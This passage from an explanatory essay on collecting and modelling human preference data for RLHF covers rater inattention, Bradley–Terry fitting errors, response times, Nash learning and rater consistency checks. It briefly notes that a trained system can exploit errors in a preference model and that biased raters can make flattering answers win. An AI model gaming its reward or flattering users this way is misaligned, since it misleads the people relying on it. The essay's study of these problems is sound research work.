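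A single "incomparable" answer therefore shows that the criteria conflict, but not which option is ahead on which criterion. The learner has to infer that from many answers, and it can settle on a wrong solution that no small adjustment improves. Drago and colleagues give an upper limit on the resulting error. Part of the limit shrinks as the data grows, while the rest depends on how often the rater answers "incomparable" and does not shrink. For two criteria, they also give a procedure that finds the best solution by solving a finite number of convex problems, but nobody has an efficient procedure for three.

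This is a smaller drawback for language models than it may seem. Their reward models are neural networks, which developers already train even though their losses are non-convex with plain comparisons too.

### Someone still has to choose

An ordinary reward model gives each answer one score, which training can then use. The four-outcome model gives each answer several scores, one for each criterion, and the best a learner can do is find the undominated policies. A policy is a rule for how the system behaves, and it is undominated if no other policy does better on one criterion without doing worse on another. For dietary advice, these policies might range from curt and exact to warm and imprecise.

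The rater's answers give no basis for choosing among them, because the rater has said that they have no preference. The developer could fix a weight for each criterion or let users set their own. Either way, the weighted sum is a single reward again, so ordinary training can use it. But somebody has set the trade-off deliberately, whereas in a forced-choice dataset it depends on what the raters happened to click.

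How much a learner can infer from the answers depends on the number of criteria. The answers always determine the sum of the criteria, and therefore which policies are best when all criteria have equal weight. With two criteria, they also determine each one separately, except for which is which and how large the conflict between them is. Every policy the learner then finds to be best for some weighting is undominated, but it may miss some other undominated policies. With three or more criteria, infinitely many sets of criteria would produce the same answers.

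The learned criteria also have no names, and the developer has to decide in advance how many there are. A developer who already knows that the criteria are accuracy and warmth could ask raters to compare the answers on each one separately. That takes more of the raters' time but avoids most of this ambiguity. Drago and colleagues illustrate their method only in a simulated grid world, so we don't yet know how well it describes human raters.

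### Asking which options to keep

Another approach avoids the "cannot say" button by changing the question. Benavoli and colleagues describe a person by a choice function, which takes a set of options and returns the ones the person would accept. In their example, a customer reports a faulty product to an online shop, and an employee can refund the money at once, refuse, or have the product sent back for inspection. Each action has a cost and may or may not comply with the shop's returns policy. An employee who rules out refusing but cannot rank the other two would keep both.

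A rater who sees A, A+ and B might keep A+ and B. If the rater has several utilities, this means at least one kept answer beats A on every one, and neither kept answer beats the other on every one. A learner can then look for several scores per answer that make both statements true. Three options allow seven possible replies, so a choice set can carry at most 2.8 bits, compared with 1 bit for a forced pair.

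The reply does not show which kept answer beats A, or whether the rater finds A+ and B equal or incomparable. Distinguishing equal from incomparable would take a small-improvement test in a later set. One rater might keep every acceptable answer while another keeps only those they could imagine choosing, so the instructions need to specify which standard to use.

### Experiments with forced and free choice

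The economist Thomas Schelling reportedly went to a bookshop to buy an encyclopedia, found two attractive ones and left with neither. Experiments that force a choice can't record this outcome. In *The Effect of Forced Choice on Choice*, Ravi Dhar and Itamar Simonson (2003) compared people who had to choose a product with people who could decline. Products in the middle of the range lost the most when people could decline, presumably because undecided people find a compromise easy to pick when they have to choose something. Forcing raters to pick the best of four answers could similarly win extra votes for bland ones. A pair has no middle option, so this result doesn't conflict with Nowlis and colleagues' finding that people lean towards the more important attribute.

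*Choice, deferral, and consistency* tests whether people choose more consistently when they are free not to choose. In two experiments, participants saw 26 menus, each with two to five headsets at similar prices. Some had to pick a headset from every menu, while others could also answer "I'm not choosing now". One participant in four won a headset from a randomly selected menu. Winners who had put off choosing from that menu paid £1 in the first experiment and 50p in the second, and those who changed an earlier choice paid £4 or £6.

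About a third of those who could defer did so at least once, and these people deferred on nearly half their menus. Among the 282 participants in the analysis, 57% of the forced group and 71% of the free group made choices that fitted a single ranking perfectly. The difference is statistically significant for the two experiments together, but not for either one alone.

Some of that gap is automatic, because people who make fewer choices have fewer chances to contradict themselves. The researchers corrected for this by subtracting the share of random choosers who would have looked consistent on the same menus. After the correction, the figures are 57% and 61%, so most of the advantage disappears. In a third experiment, with lotteries, the two groups did not differ significantly overall.

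The difference between forced and free choice was larger among indecisive people. All participants filled in a questionnaire about how hard they find decisions. In the most indecisive third, 47% were fully consistent when forced to choose and 78% when free to decline. In the most decisive third, the figures were 70% and 72%. This pattern would be expected if forcing mainly affects people who have no ranking to report, though the indecisive people in the free group probably also made fewer choices. The combined evidence, including Nielsen and Rigotti's finding of somewhat fewer cycles in free choices, suggests that letting people decline has a modest benefit.

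### The case against a "cannot say" button

The best-known objection comes from Jon Krosnick, a survey researcher who argues that many people answer with just enough effort to get by. Krosnick and colleagues (2002), in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*, analysed nine experiments in three household surveys. People were more likely to choose "no opinion" if they had less education, put in little effort or were answering later questions. Leaving the option out did not make answers less consistent over time. On this evidence, offering "no opinion" mostly loses opinions that people would have given if pressed.

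The headset experiments are a partial reply. People paid to defer, and they deferred no more often on later or larger menus, whereas tired or overwhelmed people might have deferred more. But raters paid by the item have an incentive to defer, since a quick "cannot say" earns them as much as a careful comparison. A developer can remove this incentive by asking for a short reason, so that declining takes at least as long as choosing. Including some easy pairs, such as A+ and A, also helps to identify raters who answer "cannot say" for reasons other than being unable to compare the options.

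The first headset experiment included a check of this kind by design. Some menus had only one headset, so there was nothing to compare, yet 58 people, roughly four in ten of those who could defer, deferred on at least one of them. The researchers excluded these people because their other deferrals were hard to interpret. Developers who add a "cannot say" button should expect some people to use it in unintended ways.

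A second objection is that the missing answers are unevenly distributed. Suppose 100 raters compare A with B, and 30 choose A, 10 choose B and 60 cannot say. If the developer drops the 60, A wins 75% of the remaining answers. If the developer splits them evenly, A wins 60%. With a training β of 0.1, the ideal solution would multiply the odds of A against B by about 59,000 in the first case and by about 58 in the second. Dropping the answers lets the minority with firm views decide the comparison, and they may differ from the other raters in other ways too.

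Forcing a choice does not solve this problem, because the 60 undecided raters would have to click something, and their clicks would look like everyone else's. With the button, the developer can at least fit the data both ways and compare the results. If the two fits lead to different behaviour, the raters' answers have not settled the trade-off, and someone should set it openly.

The third objection is that raters press the "cannot say" button for different reasons. Drago and colleagues cite experiments in which people put off a decision more often when the options conflicted, and others in which they did so when the options were similarly attractive. Missing information is another reason. Fitting a four-outcome model to these mixed answers would misread some raters who only wanted to look something up as having conflicting criteria.

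Offering "equal" as well removes one of these causes, as Ou and colleagues' summary task suggested. A follow-up question can separate the rest by asking whether each answer is better in some way, the rater needs more information, or both answers are too poor to choose between. Only the first reply belongs in the "incomparable" class. Costa-Gomes and colleagues also suggest letting people return to a question after thinking about it.

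The reasons are useful even to a developer who never fits a four-outcome model. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, describe a user who feels tired and has trouble concentrating. A rater might prioritise being accurate, sending the user to a doctor or keeping the user calm, and each priority favours a different reply. A forced click does not record which priority decided the choice. Buyl and colleagues analysed two public safety datasets and found that raters had a lot of this discretion and often used it arbitrarily. If many raters report the same conflict, the developer can write a rule for it.

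Adding the button may also change the answers of people who never press it. *Rejectable Choice Sets*, a study of consumers, argues that merely offering a no-choice option can change how people decide among the other options. A developer who wants to add the button halfway through a project can check for this by first giving it to a random half of the raters and comparing how the two halves answer the pairs on which almost nobody used it.

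## Fitting a reward when raters have limited attention

A "cannot say" button helps only raters who know they cannot judge. Someone who skims two answers and misses a dangerous mistake in one has no reason to press it. They click on the answer they like better, and their click looks the same as a careful rater's. How much this distorts the fitted reward depends on whether raters miss about as much in every comparison or far more in some.

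### One level of noise for every comparison

Reward learning usually treats an imperfect rater as a noisy one. The standard formula adds a single number, m, to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m(rA − rB))).

Researchers call this the Boltzmann-rational model and m the rationality parameter. They usually write m as β, but here β stands for the training penalty. At m = 0 the rater chooses at random. If A is better by 1, a rater with m = 0.5 chooses it 62% of the time, and a rater with m = 2 chooses it 88% of the time.

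The model correctly implies that people make more mistakes when two options are close, and that a noise level that is the same for every comparison doesn't change the ranking. The log odds of a choice (the natural logarithm of its odds) equal m times the difference in score. If m is the same for all comparisons, a Bradley–Terry fit recovers every score multiplied by m, which keeps them in the same order. Halving m halves the fitted scores, which affects training in the same way as doubling the penalty β, so a developer who tunes β will correct for it without noticing.

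But the noise level does vary, at least between people. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, reanalysed a laboratory task in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so they knew the true difference in each pair. The equivalent of m ranged from 0.45 to 2.70 across people. At those values, the least sensitive person would choose correctly about 61% of the time when the bars were one step apart, and the most sensitive about 94%.

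### Attention as a cost

The economist Christopher Sims proposed in 2003 that people ration their attention. Looking closely takes effort, so they look only as closely as the decision seems to deserve. Economists call this rational inattention. Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay later showed that if this effort is proportional to the information a person takes in, choices follow a formula much like the one above. The multiplier is then one divided by the effort per unit of information, and an extra term captures what the person tends to choose before looking.

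Xing applies this idea to ratings:

log odds of A over B = default tendency + attention multiplier × true difference.

The true difference is how much better A would seem to a rater who had taken in everything relevant. The attention multiplier is the earlier m, but it can now vary from pair to pair. The default tendency covers anything that sways the choice regardless of merit, such as the order of the answers on the screen or a confident tone. Xing presents the formula as an assumption motivated by rational inattention, because the theory yields it exactly only under special conditions.

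Suppose a third answer about salt, C, recommends a salt substitute that can be dangerous with some blood-pressure drugs. Raters who compare C with A, which never mentions substitutes, may not notice the problem, even though the true difference between the two answers may be large. If B warns against substitutes, raters who compare C with B will probably notice the problem.

A large difference that raters mostly miss can produce the same choices as a small difference they see clearly. A true difference of 2 with a multiplier of 0.1 gives log odds of 0.2, and so does a true difference of 0.2 with a multiplier of 1. In both cases raters choose the better answer about 55% of the time, and a Bradley–Terry fit puts the answers 0.2 apart. That estimate is correct for the second pair but ten times too small for the first, where the worse answer has a serious flaw.

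Incomparability is a third possible cause of an even split. Xing's formula omits it by assuming that a fully attentive rater would have a complete ranking. The formula from Benavoli and colleagues, in which noise grows as two criteria conflict more, also amounts to a multiplier that differs from pair to pair, but that multiplier falls because the criteria conflict. More time and better information should shift the split if the difference between the answers is hidden, and a small improvement to one answer should shift it if they are close. If neither changes the split, the rater probably has no ranking of the two answers.

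Default tendencies cause a different problem because they can lead raters to favor the worse answer. Suppose A is truly better by 1 and the multiplier m is 0.5, but B's warm tone gives it a default advantage of 0.8. The log odds of A over B are then 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so raters choose B 57% of the time. If every answer has a fixed bonus like this, the Bradley–Terry model fits the data perfectly, with each score equal to m times the true value plus the bonus. The choices don't contradict each other, so checking them for cycles would not reveal the error.

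### Three correct majorities and a wrong ranking

Xing's main example shows what uneven attention can do even without default tendencies. Three answers, A, B and C, have true values of 2, 1 and 0. For some small number e, the log odds are e for A over B, e for A over C, and 5e for B over C. With e = 0.4, the figures are:

| Pair | True difference | Multiplier | Log odds | Raters' choices | Fitted model |
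|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A over C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% | 73% |
| B over C | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 88% | 75% |

The salt answers could produce this pattern, since C's flaw is obvious next to B and easy to miss next to A.

Bradley–Terry scores can match a set of log odds only if they add up around every loop. A's lead over B plus B's lead over C must equal A's lead over C. Here the first two sum to 6e and the third is e, so no scores fit. As before, the best-fitting scores match each answer's total of wins. For small log odds, a chance of winning is about one half plus a quarter of the log odds, so matching the wins means matching the sums of log odds. With C's score set at 0, and A's and B's written as x and y, the conditions are:

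A: (x − y) + x = e + e

B: (y − x) + y = −e + 5e

These reduce to 2x − y = 2e and 2y − x = 4e, so x = 8e/3 and y = 10e/3. The fit ranks B above A, although the majority of raters is right on each pair, preferring A to B, A to C and B to C.

The table shows why. A wins 60% of the time against each rival, for a total of 120. B wins only 40% against A but 88% against C, for a total of 128, so its frequent wins over C put it ahead in the fit. At e = 0.4 the exact scores are about 0.98 for A and 1.11 for B, and with a training β of 0.1 the ideal solution would multiply the odds of B against A by about 3.4. More raters would not change this ranking, but it depends partly on which comparisons the developer collects. For small e, A ranks first if raters see B against C less than a third as often as each of the other pairs.

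### What choices alone cannot show

In this example, the choices still reveal the right order, because the majority picks the better answer in each pair. This holds whenever raters have no default tendencies and pay at least some attention to every pair. But the choices don't determine the sizes of the differences. With suitable multipliers, true values of 100, 1 and 0 would fit the same choices as 2, 1 and 0.

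If raters may have default tendencies, a developer cannot recover even the ranking of the answers by true value from the raters' choices. For any true values and any multipliers, the developer can subtract multiplier × difference in true value from the observed log odds, call the remainder the default, and fit the data exactly. Xing concludes that a larger reward model, a statistical prior or more clicks of the same kind cannot by themselves recover what raters would think on reflection. Something from outside the choices has to limit the possible explanations, such as an experiment that swaps the order of the answers to measure one of the defaults.

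Even when a developer knows the multiplier and there is no default, low attention is expensive. Suppose the task is only to decide whether A is better than B by d or worse by d, with a chance of error of at most p. Xing proves that the number of independent labels, n, must satisfy

n ≥ 4(1 − 2p)² / (m²d²).

With p at 5% and d at 1, the minimum is about 4 labels when m is 1, about 324 when m is 0.1, and about 32,400 when m is 0.01. Cutting attention by a factor of ten raises the minimum about a hundredfold, and when m is 0, no number of labels is enough. A simple majority vote would need more than the minimum, about 1,080 labels when m is 0.1.

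This matters for systems that select which pairs raters compare. Many select the pair whose outcome is hardest to predict, which is normally the most informative one. But a hidden pair stays near 50–50 however often raters see it, so such a system could keep selecting it and gain almost no information. Money may be better spent on fewer, more careful comparisons.

### The Arena test

If attention varies between pairs, log odds from real comparisons should not sum to zero around loops. Xing looked for this in 57,477 votes from Arena, then called Chatbot Arena. He dropped the ties, which made up 31% of the votes, and kept only pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes. That left 32 connected models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes.

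He then split the log odds into a part that one score per model can reproduce and a cyclic part that no scores can. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the total, measured by squared size. Chance produces some cycles, so Xing generated 2,000 artificial sets of votes from the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores. The cyclic part averaged 2.5% in these sets and reached 4.2% in only about 0.8% of them. A single score per model therefore does not fully explain the votes.

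Using the best-fitting scores instead of the actual win rates loses little information, about 0.0034 bits per comparison, or roughly 0.0013 after a correction for noise. No individual cycle stands out either. One score per model is still a good summary for ranking whole models.

The result also depends on how ties are treated. It holds when the minimum number of votes per pair is 50 or 200, but counting ties as half wins weakens it to p = 0.06, and adding rarely compared pairs as well makes it insignificant. Xing suggests that the ties dilute the signal. But dropping them could also create some of the signal, because under Rao and Kupper's threshold model, the log-odds among the remaining votes do not sum exactly to zero around a loop of comparisons, even if everyone shares a single scale.

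The test also doesn't show that inattention caused the cycles. The votes come from many people and many prompts, and pooling people who disagree can create a cycle by itself, as it did with the Paris descriptions. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives a similar case and concludes that the Bradley–Terry model would be valid there only for one individual's answers. Finding the cause would require repeated answers from the same raters. Pooling could also hide cycles, because a model's overall win rate averages any prompts where raters miss its mistakes with those where they catch them.

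### Weighting raters and answers by reliability

One response is to estimate m for each rater. *Relatively Rational*, a 2024 workshop paper, estimates m and the values of the options together, assuming that all raters share those values. Choices can identify only the ratio between two raters' reliability. If one rater's log odds are always twice another's, the first is twice as reliable, but both could still be careful or careless. Assuming shared values is risky because a careful rater with unusual values looks like a careless one, and the method would give both less weight. A single m per rater also cannot fix Xing's example, where attention differs between pairs.

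Another approach is to set m separately for each answer a rater gives. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use a language model as a judge of the raters. The judge estimates D, the probability that the chosen response reflects a cognitive bias, and the training loss then uses

m = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D))),

where θ sets how much suspicion the method tolerates and k sets how sharply the weight falls beyond that. With k at 10 and θ at 0.5, for example, a choice with D = 0.1 gets a weight of 0.98 and a choice with D = 0.9 gets 0.02.

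A typical bias is the conjunction fallacy. People read about Linda, a former student activist, and most judge it likelier that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller, which is impossible. Horter and colleagues took questions like this from two existing datasets and turned each into a pair of responses, one correct and one biased. They then simulated the raters by marking the biased response as preferred more often than the correct one in most of their tests. On the larger dataset, the language model gave the correct answer 42.4% of the time before training. After training, the results were:

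| Biased labels for each correct one | Correct answers, fixed m | Correct answers, m set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

When m was fixed, a three-to-one majority for the biased response was enough to remove nearly all correct answers, because training magnifies majorities. Lower fixed values of m and random values did no better.

The method works because a label's weight depends on which response the rater chose. If both possible choices in a pair got the same low weight, the biased response would still be favored three to one. For the correct response to be favored, its labels need more than three times the weight of labels for the biased one. In Xing's terms, the method therefore corrects a default tendency more than a lack of attention.

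The improvement also depends heavily on the judge. For the 21 types of bias that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, the share of correct answers rose by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed m. For the four types where the judge did little better than chance, it rose by at most one point. On the larger dataset the judge was right about 82% of the time overall, while three-quarters of the simulated labels were wrong, so most of the useful information came from the judge. The comparisons were with fixed and random weights, so we can't tell whether training directly on the judge's choices would have worked as well.

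These questions have correct answers, but many rating tasks do not. A judge that treated a preference for warmth as a bias would discount every vote for B, and the reward model would reflect the judge's view of the trade-off. Horter and colleagues acknowledge this risk of paternalism, and defend the method for cases where long-running psychological research has shown that people choose less rationally.

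### Response times

People usually choose faster when they have a strong preference, so the time they take might reveal what the click leaves out. Psychologists describe this with the drift-diffusion model. The rater gathers noisy evidence about the two options until it reaches a threshold on one side. The evidence drifts towards the better option at a speed equal to the difference in value, v, and the threshold, b, reflects the rater's caution. The chance of choosing the better option is

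1 / (1 + exp(−2bv)).

*Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) notes that this kind of model becomes the Bradley–Terry model if one ignores response times. Choices alone reveal only the product of b and v. A hasty rater with b = 1 and v = 1 and a cautious one with b = 2 and v = 0.5 both choose the better option 88% of the time, but the model predicts that the cautious one takes four times as long.

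Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use response times to recover the average preference of raters who disagree. Suppose one in three raters values A above B by 3, and the rest value B above A by 1. A leads by a third of a point on average, but with b = 1, B wins 59% of the choices. The raters who prefer A answer more than twice as fast as the others. Echenique and colleagues prove that choices and response times together give the correct average in large samples, even if each rater answers only once and anonymously. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) similarly shows that adapting a reward model to new raters is impossible in general from choices alone, but possible in theory when response times are added.

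The proof by Echenique and colleagues requires all raters to share the same threshold. If some raters are simply hastier than others, the method overestimates the strength of their preferences. They tested it on real data from 98 people who chose between a smaller sum of money today and $10 later. The estimate based on response times had a cosine similarity of about 0.998 (1 is a perfect match) with the average of individually fitted preferences, compared with 0.993 to 0.994 for choices alone. The improvement is consistent with the theory but small.

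For language models the evidence is less encouraging. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) ranks each rater's comparisons by speed and trains the reward model to give the faster ones larger differences in score. Because it compares times only within one rater, it needs no shared threshold. In simulations, the method needed 61% to 83% of the data to match ordinary Bradley–Terry training. On MultiPref, a dataset of real ratings from 227 crowdworkers, response times did not help. The researchers suspect this is because the workers also had to explain each preference and report its strength, which made the times harder to interpret.

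Agreement among the four people who rated each pair was a better signal than speed. Using it instead raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 3.0 percentage points. But this method treats disagreement as a sign of a small difference, which Xing warns is a mistake when the difference is hidden.

Response times may not reveal hidden differences either. In the task with the tilted bars, average times fell from 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest differences. Xing calculates that a response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference, while a choice carried almost none, and argues that times could therefore help distinguish a close pair from a hidden one. But the bars were in plain view, and a rater who never notices C's dangerous advice will take as long as if it were not there. A slow answer can also mean that the rater cannot compare the options,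 since "don't know" was the slowest reply in Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment.

### Dropping the single score

A general preference model takes both answers as input and predicts how often raters would choose the first. It can represent cyclic preferences because it doesn't have to give each answer a separate score. But without these scores, training has no single number to maximise.

Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces the score with a game. In the version that *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) describes, two players each try to produce the output that raters would prefer, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The goal of training is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) notes that, without the penalty, raters would prefer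 the resulting model's output to any other model's at least half the time.

In Xing's example the equilibrium is always to answer A, because A beats both rivals 60% of the time, so Nash learning avoids the error in the Bradley–Terry fit. When food, art and romance beat each other in a cycle, each by two to one, the equilibrium gives each a third of the answers. Nash learning also works well for the salt answers. If A+ beats A 90% of the time and both split evenly with B, the equilibrium never uses A but allows any split between A+ and B. The drift penalty keeps that split fairly close to the starting model's, whereas the fitted scores in the earlier example multiplied the odds of A+ against B by about 300.

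Nash learning still relies on the raters' choices, so if a default tendency makes a flattering answer win most comparisons, the equilibrium favours flattery. The method also ignores the strength of preferences, so it would pick B in the example where one rater in three strongly prefers A. Echenique and colleagues cite a proof that it nonetheless has the best worst-case guarantee for average value when only choices are available.

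Researchers have raised other objections. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that preparing for the worst possible opponent makes the method pessimistic, and that this may be the wrong goal for a language model. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) points out that a system can exploit errors in a general preference model, just as it can in an ordinary reward model. In favour of the approach, *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that a version with several opponents consistently beat earlier Nash methods on instruction-following benchmarks. That comparison is between Nash methods, so it is weak evidence of how much they improve on a single score.

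### Training raters to fit the model

A developer can try to change how raters answer instead of changing the model to fit the raters. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this with short clips of a delivery vehicle on a grid. The vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Participants learned these rules, then said which of two clips they preferred.

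A learning algorithm has to assume what it means when a rater prefers one clip to another. Under the partial-return model, people prefer the clip that earns more points, while under the regret model they prefer the one whose decisions are closer to the best possible ones. The models predict different preferences when the vehicle in one clip picks up a coin while driving the wrong way and the vehicle in the other heads for the destination without a coin.

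The researchers tried three ways of steering people towards one model or the other. Showing each clip's points or regret on the screen worked for both models, with about 40 people in each group. A real developer couldn't do this, because it requires knowing the true reward. Teaching people to work out the points or regret themselves also worked for both, with ten people per group. Changing only the question had smaller effects. "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers significantly towards partial return, but "Which path reflects better decision-making?" did not move them significantly towards regret.

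Training did not always carry over to a new task. People trained on partial return in the delivery grid still followed it when they judged clips of a spaceship with different rules, but those trained on regret matched the regret model no better than untrained people did. The regret group also reported more trouble focusing, so the calculation may have tired them. Untrained people were already closer to regret than to partial return, which left less room for improvement.

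When raters' preferences agreed more closely with the model, the algorithm usually learned a better reward. But people trained on partial return in the original task followed that model closely, and the algorithm still learned worse rewards from their answers than from those of untrained people. The researchers attribute this to the partial-return model, which can leave the true reward undetermined. A preference model therefore needs to let the algorithm recover what raters value, as well as being one they can follow.

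These experiments are only indirect evidence about rating text. The groups were mostly small, and participants already knew the true value of everything on the screen, so nothing was hidden and no criteria conflicted. The researchers also left out "can't tell" answers. The two models differ little for single responses from a language model, but they could differ more for long conversations or tasks with many steps.

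Raters' beliefs about the system also affect their answers. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. A rater who expects perfect driving will prefer the cliff road, and a car that learns from this preference may drive off the edge if it is less skilled. In the paper's human study, priming participants with different beliefs about the system's abilities significantly changed their preferences. The paper's theory implies that raters should judge by what the system will be able to do after training, so developers should tell them what abilities it is likely to have.

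The most direct remedy for hidden differences is to raise the attention multiplier. A developer could take a sample of near-even pairs where a mistake would be serious, and give some raters more time, reference material or a list of claims to check. If the split changes, the original raters had probably missed something, and collecting more quick ratings would waste money. Xing recommends being especially suspicious of near-even splits on safety questions, but leaves it to future work to show which kinds of help raise attention.

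## Checking whether a rater's answers are consistent

Giving raters more time or better reference material costs money, and it only helps if they lacked time or information. A cheaper first step is to check whether a rater gives the same answer when asked the same question twice.

### Asking the same question again

The simplest check shows the rater a pair they have already judged. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, work out what to expect. They assume that a rater judges a share η of the pairs carefully and clicks at random on the rest, and that even a careful rater guesses on a share δ of pairs. The chance that the two answers agree is then

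1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2.

A rater who always clicks at random agrees with themselves half the time. When δ is 0.1, a rater who is always careful agrees with themselves 95% of the time, and one who is careful on 80% of pairs does so 86% of the time.

The usual alternative to repeating questions is to compare the rater with an expert, which works badly when reasonable people disagree. If 70% of careful raters and 70% of experts would choose A, a careful rater matches a random expert only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. Liu and colleagues calculate that on three of four real preference datasets, an expert would have to inspect 100 to 500 labels per rater to reach a usable verdict. Repeating questions takes fewer labels, but only if raters disagree with each other more than with their own earlier answers. A rater who chooses A 70% of the time when asked the same question repeatedly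 also agrees with themselves just 58% of the time.

A low score therefore has several explanations. Agreement of 80% could come from a rater who ignores 40% of the pairs or from one who reads everything but wavers on 40%. Including some easy repeats, such as A+ against A, helps distinguish these raters, because a careful rater should get those right both times.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with a minimum of 15 to 20 repeats per rater. They suggest placing at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat so that the rater doesn't simply remember the first answer. In their example, 500 repeats at 50 cents each add $250 to a budget of $5,000. Twenty repeats are enough to identify a rater who answers at random but not to rank raters who are all fairly careful, because a consistency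 score of 86% from 20 repeats has a margin of error of about 15 points either way.

A high consistency score shows only that a rater's answers follow some stable rule. A rater who always clicks the option on the left scores 100% if the layout stays the same.

### Swapping the order and changing the wording

A rater who always picks the answer in the same position will contradict themselves every time the two answers are swapped. To detect this, a developer can swap the answers in about half of the repeated comparisons and score the swapped and unswapped comparisons separately.

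Most position habits are weaker than this. Suppose raters choose A 80% of the time when it is on the left and 60% when it is on the right. The log odds are 1.39 and 0.41. Xing's formula adds the pull of the left side to the first figure and subtracts it from the second, so the pull is half the difference between them, 0.49. The average, 0.90, is A's lead without the pull, which corresponds to choosing A 71% of the time. Swapping the answers can't detect a bias toward long answers or a warm tone, because an answer's length and tone stay the same when its position changes.

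Rewording changes the phrasing of the question or the text being judged but keeps the substance. In Ghafouri and colleagues' examples, "Is this response helpful?" can become "Does this response assist the user effectively?", but "accurate" can't become "accurate and complete", because that adds a criterion. They would also accept replacing "harmful" with "dangerous", which seems riskier, since an insult can be harmful without being dangerous.

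If a rater's answer changes when the wording changes, the rater may be responding to surface features. But people also contradict themselves when the wording stays the same, so only disagreement beyond the level found with identical repeats is evidence that the wording affected the answer.

None of these checks detects a rater who understands the question differently from everyone else. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can pass every check. To find the difference, researchers have to interview raters or compare how different groups of raters judge the same items.

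### Near-duplicates in two datasets

Few preference datasets contain planned repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for accidental ones in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' answers. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. The researchers used a small language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then paired prompts that had similar lists and were rated by the same person. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of the shifts in a person's scores. By this count, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

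The 673 PluriHarms observations come from only seven pairs of prompts. For four of those pairs, which supply 392 observations, the researchers judged one prompt more harmful than the other, so raters should have scored them differently. For example, one of the two prompts about a school's records asked for more personal details than the other. By the appendix's figures, in about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases the rater scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, which the appendix classes as consistent. Under the appendix's stricter count, there are 78 strong inconsistencies, or 11.6% of the observations.

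The other three pairs come closest to a real test of rewording. On these, a rater's two scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded version. The average score for this pair also fell from 80 to 65 between the two versions, while the averages for the other two pairs hardly moved. Technical vocabulary may have swayed many raters, or they may have seen a real difference that the researcher who classified the pairs did not. Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice, so these figures can't be compared with how consistently people score identical prompts.

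In PRISM, 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical answers. In the other 70, the answers differed at least slightly, so the rater may have had a reason to score them differently. In an appendix, the same count on a much larger pool gives a rate of about 55%, whether the prompts are identical or only loosely similar. If making the prompts more alike doesn't reduce the rate, the gaps in scores probably come from something else, such as the answers.

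That leaves 44 cases in which someone scored the same answer from the same model to the same prompt twice, with gaps of 15 to 90 points. One person gave the reply to "Hello" a 10, a 50 and a 100. The researchers sorted the cases by what they thought lay behind them:

| Explanation | Cases |
|---|---|
| No real preference | 25 |
| Preference constructed on the spot | 14 |
| Mistake in doing the task | 4 |
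| Real but unsettled view | 1 |

The researchers sorted the cases by whether they could imagine anyone having a preference about the content, so it is almost true by definition that all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk went into the first group. A bigger problem is that they selected the 44 cases because the scores differed. The failure rate can't be calculated without also knowing how many identical repeats received matching scores, and 44 failures would be alarming out of 50 repeats but not out of 600.

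The paper's most quoted result is that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues use "inconsistent" in a different sense from this section. For each rater, they divided the variation in scores within a theme, such as privacy, by the variation among randomly grouped prompts, and they counted a high ratio as inconsistent. A rater who sees a big difference between mild and serious privacy violations also gets a high ratio, so the filter may remove some of the more discerning people. The appendix reports that 17 prompts flipped when only the less variable half of the raters judged them and 11 when only the more variable half did, but it doesn't explain how either number relates to 18.6%. The verdicts came from samples of five raters, so removing a random half of the raters would also flip some close calls,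 and the paper doesn't report how many.

The less variable raters also scored prompts as about 13 points more harmful on average, so filtering out the others would push a model towards strictness. The researchers acknowledge that they have not tested whether this would make a better reward model. It is still worrying that some raters give the same text very different scores, and that most datasets contain no repeated items that would reveal this.

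### Counting cycles

The next check is to count the cycles in a rater's answers about every pair in a small set. A rater who flipped a coin for each pair would produce a cycle among three items a quarter of the time, so a single cycle means little, and larger sets give a better measure of consistency.

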